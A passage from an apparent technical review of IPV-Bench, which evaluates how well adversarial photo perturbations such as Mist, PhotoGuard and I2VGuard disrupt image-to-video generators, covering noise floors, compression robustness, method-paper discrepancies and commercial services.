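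The first version of the benchmark had no noise floor, and one of its findings now looks doubtful. JPEG compression removed most of the protections' effect on VBench scores but hardly changed their FVD. The team concluded that the protections had shifted the videos in a way that compression left fairly stable. A simpler explanation is that much of the FVD came from chance in the first place. Random noise had an average FVD of 0.0266 in that version, slightly above PhotoGuard's 0.026. (The scale differs from the current version's.)

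### Random noise as a control

A protection that exceeds the noise floor has changed the videos, but any disturbance to a photo might do the same. The benchmark therefore includes photos with random noise, which moves every colour value by a random amount of up to 16 levels and uses no knowledge of any model. If the random noise also exceeds the floor, a protection must change the videos more than the noise does to show that its computed pattern matters.

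Uniform noise of this size is quite a demanding control because it alters a photo more than any of the five protections except Mist. The noise has a typical change of about 9 levels and a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 29 dB. A protection that damages the video no more than random noise does may still be preferable because it is harder to see.

### Four effects in twenty tests

IPV-Bench tested five protections on four video models. Only four of the 20 protection-model pairs showed an effect above the noise floor. Random noise exceeded that floor on two models. No protection had a measurable effect on Seedance.

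Mist disrupted the videos most, but it also damaged the photos most. The next table shows PSNR for the protected photos, where higher means less damage, and the percentage by which each protection lowered VBench's subject consistency score.

| Protection | PSNR of photo | Wan 2.2 | SkyReels-V2 | SVD | Seedance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | 27.1 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| VGMShield | 31.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
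| PhotoGuard | 31.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| EditShield | 34.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| I2VGuard | 35.1 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

I2VGuard changed the photos least but still had a clear effect on Wan. It also lowered Wan's aesthetic quality by 19.9%, more than Mist did. It had very little effect on the other three models.

Mist lowered subject consistency on Seedance by 6.6%, which seems to contradict the finding that nothing affected that model. I2VGuard presented a smaller drop, 4.5% on SVD, as a success. But the Seedance clips looked almost as good as before. Their aesthetic quality didn't fall, and their imaging quality fell by 4.5%, compared with 20.6% on Wan.

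The score may have dropped because Seedance removed Mist's visible pattern from the photo. Subject consistency compares each frame with the first frame and with the one before it, so the score would fall if the first frame carried the pattern and the later ones didn't. Comparing the later frames with the clean photo would show whether this happened. Until someone does that, the drop is poor evidence that Mist protects anyone from Seedance.

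The protections barely affected motion. Motion smoothness fell by more than 1% in only two of the 20 protection-model pairs, Mist and I2VGuard on Wan. No protection lowered the match between video and prompt by more than 1.8% in any domain. This gives no sign that the protections stopped people in the clips from doing what the prompt described, though it doesn't prove that they did it.

Faces, where the potential harm is greatest, were harder to protect than some other kinds of picture. Averaged over all protections and models, aesthetic quality fell by 2.9% for faces and 9.6% for natural scenes. Subject consistency also fell by 2.9% for faces, slightly less than for artworks. But VBench does not measure whether a face still belongs to the same person, so a protection that changed the person's identity without degrading the video would appear to have little effect.

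### After compression and noise

To test how well the effects last, Li, Sheng and colleagues used the 150 photos that produced the liveliest videos. They processed the protected photos in three ways before generating videos: JPEG compression at 75% quality, random noise with a standard deviation of 16 levels, and fairly heavy H.264 video compression, such as a video-sharing site might apply.

Mist's effect on SVD disappeared after each of the three, while I2VGuard's effect on Wan survived them all. The paper describes every pair as undermined, but its own figures contradict this. The error matters because the surviving pair is the benchmark's best result for protection.

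It is plausible that I2VGuard's protection survives JPEG compression. In the first version of the benchmark, compression removed much of the noise from photos with random noise added, raising their PSNR by 5.3 dB, but it raised the PSNR of photos protected with I2VGuard by only 0.01 dB. Such a broad, smooth pattern would be hard for JPEG to remove. However, the benchmark's implementation of I2VGuard changed a good deal between versions, so the current perturbations may not have the same structure.

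The test with added noise is harder to interpret because the noise might have made Wan produce unusual videos even without I2VGuard. The noise is considerably stronger than the random-noise control, and in the first version even much weaker noise raised Wan's FVD whichever protection the photo had. Putting unprotected photos through the same three processes would separate the effect of the processing from that of the protection.

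### Why method papers report clearer effects

Papers that introduce new protections usually report that older ones work, but less well than the new one. In their tests of LETHE, Li, Xing and colleagues found that I2VGuard cut identity similarity (ISM) on Wan 2.1 from 0.817 to 0.582. Such results are hard to reconcile with IPV-Bench, where 16 of 20 protection-model pairs show no measurable effect, but several differences between the tests help explain the discrepancy.

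The version of Wan is probably a minor factor. LETHE's tests used the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1, while IPV-Bench used the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, which has a different variational autoencoder (VAE). These differences could easily change the size of an effect, but I2VGuard had a clear effect on both versions, so the two studies roughly agree about I2VGuard on Wan. The choice of Wan also can't explain the weak results on SVD, SkyReels and Seedance.

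A more important difference is which model each perturbation was computed on. For the scores above, Li, Xing and colleagues computed each perturbation on the model they then tested, which is the most favourable case for the photo's owner. In the first version of IPV-Bench, PhotoGuard and Mist targeted Stable Diffusion, EditShield targeted an image editor based on it, and I2VGuard and VGMShield targeted SVD. The current version appears to use the same targets, and if so, most of its 20 pairs test whether a perturbation transfers to a model it was not computed on.

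Vu and colleagues' tests of Anti-I2V support this explanation. On the same 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2, Mist and VGMShield perturbations computed on CogVideoX lowered ISM, which measures facial likeness directly, by less than 7%. Both protections therefore had little effect on likeness when transferred to a different model. I2VGuard's result doesn't fit this explanation, because its perturbation was computed on SVD and should work best there, but it did much better on Wan.

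That oddity may come from the implementation. In IPV-Bench, I2VGuard lowered subject consistency on SVD by 0.9%. The supplement to *I2VGuard* reports a 4.5% drop on the same kind of model with a smaller budget, and a 1.0% drop for random noise. I2VGuard therefore did no better in the benchmark than random noise did in the original tests. *I2VGuard* excluded static clips and recommended adjusting the settings for each case, which may account for some of the gap.

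IPV-Bench had to use its own implementation of I2VGuard. The first version, based on the published description, produced photos with a PSNR of 25.5. The current version produces 35.1, which means the typical change to a colour value is a third as large. Lee and colleagues measured 30.7 for their own version on CogVideoX, with half the budget. These can hardly be the same attack, so the benchmark's results for I2VGuard partly reflect how it was reimplemented.

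The measures also differ. Li, Xing and colleagues compared each generated face with the person in the original photo, so differences between photos largely cancel out. FVD compares whole sets of videos, and faces make up only a fifth of the pictures in IPV-Bench, so a moderate loss of likeness could easily stay below the noise floor. The results therefore neither demonstrate nor rule out an effect for the 16 pairs below the floor.

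FVD can detect a strong protection, though. Zhou and colleagues used it to test DORMANT and several older methods on eight pose-driven generators. The average FVD was 382 for clean photos, 622 for VGMShield, 687 for the second version of Mist, 913 for PhotoGuard and 1,213 for DORMANT. These scores measure distance from real footage, so they can't be compared with IPV-Bench's, and the footage came from only ten videos cut into short pieces. But a threefold increase across eight generators is unlikely to be chance. These generators have much in common with Stable Diffusion, which again suggests that the similarity between the surrogate and the adversary's model matters more than the choice of score.

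*Anti-Prompt* raises a different objection to tests like IPV-Bench. It argues that average quality scores miss much of what protection achieves, because one obvious failure, such as an arm that bends the wrong way, can make a video useless for deception. This is a fair point about a single clip, but an adversary who sees the bad arm can generate the clip again or cut it before the arm moves. A protection that causes occasional failures may therefore only delay them by a few minutes.

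IPV-Bench includes no method first published after I2VGuard, so it leaves out Vid-Freeze, Anti-I2V, Immune2V, Anti-Prompt, LETHE and I2V-DETACH. It also omits DORMANT, which is older. Some of the omitted methods transferred better than the older methods in their developers' own tests. IPV-Bench is good evidence that the older protections are unreliable across models, but it doesn't show whether the newer ones are.

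### Tests on commercial services

The Seedance test is the most careful published test of I2V protections on a commercial service, because it used 500 pictures, a random-noise control and a noise floor. Earlier tests gave results more favourable to protection, but they were weaker. For example, Pang and colleagues based their reported success with VGMShield on Gen-2 and Pika on one photo of a rocket launch.

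Zhou and colleagues reported much larger effects for DORMANT. They measured how closely the generated frames resembled the original photo, using DINO features, on four commercial video services:

| Service | Clean photo | Protected photo |
|---|---|---|
| Viva | 0.888 | 0.486 |
| Gen-2 | 0.752 | 0.604 |
| DreaMoving | 0.764 | 0.563 |
| Ying | 0.729 | 0.472 |

These drops of 20% to 45% are too large to dismiss. However, DORMANT's budget in this test was 32/255, twice IPV-Bench's, and its protected photos were compared with clean photos rather than photos with random noise of the same strength. The services also date from 2024, when more of them may have resembled the open models that DORMANT used as surrogates. Running DORMANT on Seedance at 16/255 would show how much of its success came from the method.

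More recent results are closer to IPV-Bench's. On Luma Ray 3.2, Lee and colleagues found that subject consistency fell from 94.7 without protection to 90.7 with I2V-DETACH, 91.0 with Anti-I2V and 92.8 with EditShield. They tested only 30 photos and reported no random-noise result for this model. A four-point drop on Luma is not strong evidence of protection, because in IPV-Bench Mist caused a larger drop on Seedance and still did not exceed the noise floor on FVD.

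Commercial services may resize, compress or filter a photo before their model receives it, and outsiders can't tell which of these steps weakened a perturbation. The services also change quickly. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 is already among the highest-ranked I2V models, so even the Seedance test used a version that many adversaries will no longer use.

### What a photo's owner can conclude

Someone who posts a photo has to choose one perturbation before the adversary chooses a model, so averages over several models are a poor guide for the owner. Mist may spoil a clip from SVD, but only if no site compresses the photo first, and the adversary can switch to Seedance by opening a new account and paying a few cents. I2VGuard seems to remain effective on Wan 2.2, but the owner can't control which model the adversary uses.

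Protection is not a good reason to post a photo that one would otherwise keep private. If the owner was going to post the photo anyway, a faint perturbation does little harm and may spoil some attempts to animate it. This benefit is hard to get at present, because I2VGuard, which best balances damage to the video against damage to the photo, is the only one of the five protections without public code.

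Protection also does little if an unprotected copy is already online, because the adversary can use that copy and has nothing to purify. Nor does protecting a new portrait help much if other clear photos of the person's face are online, since any of them can serve as the source photo. Protection is more useful for an artist's unpublished picture, because the protected file may be the only one in circulation. But Mist, the most disruptive of the five protections, leaves artworks with a PSNR of 27.0, and few illustrators will want to show their work with that much degradation.
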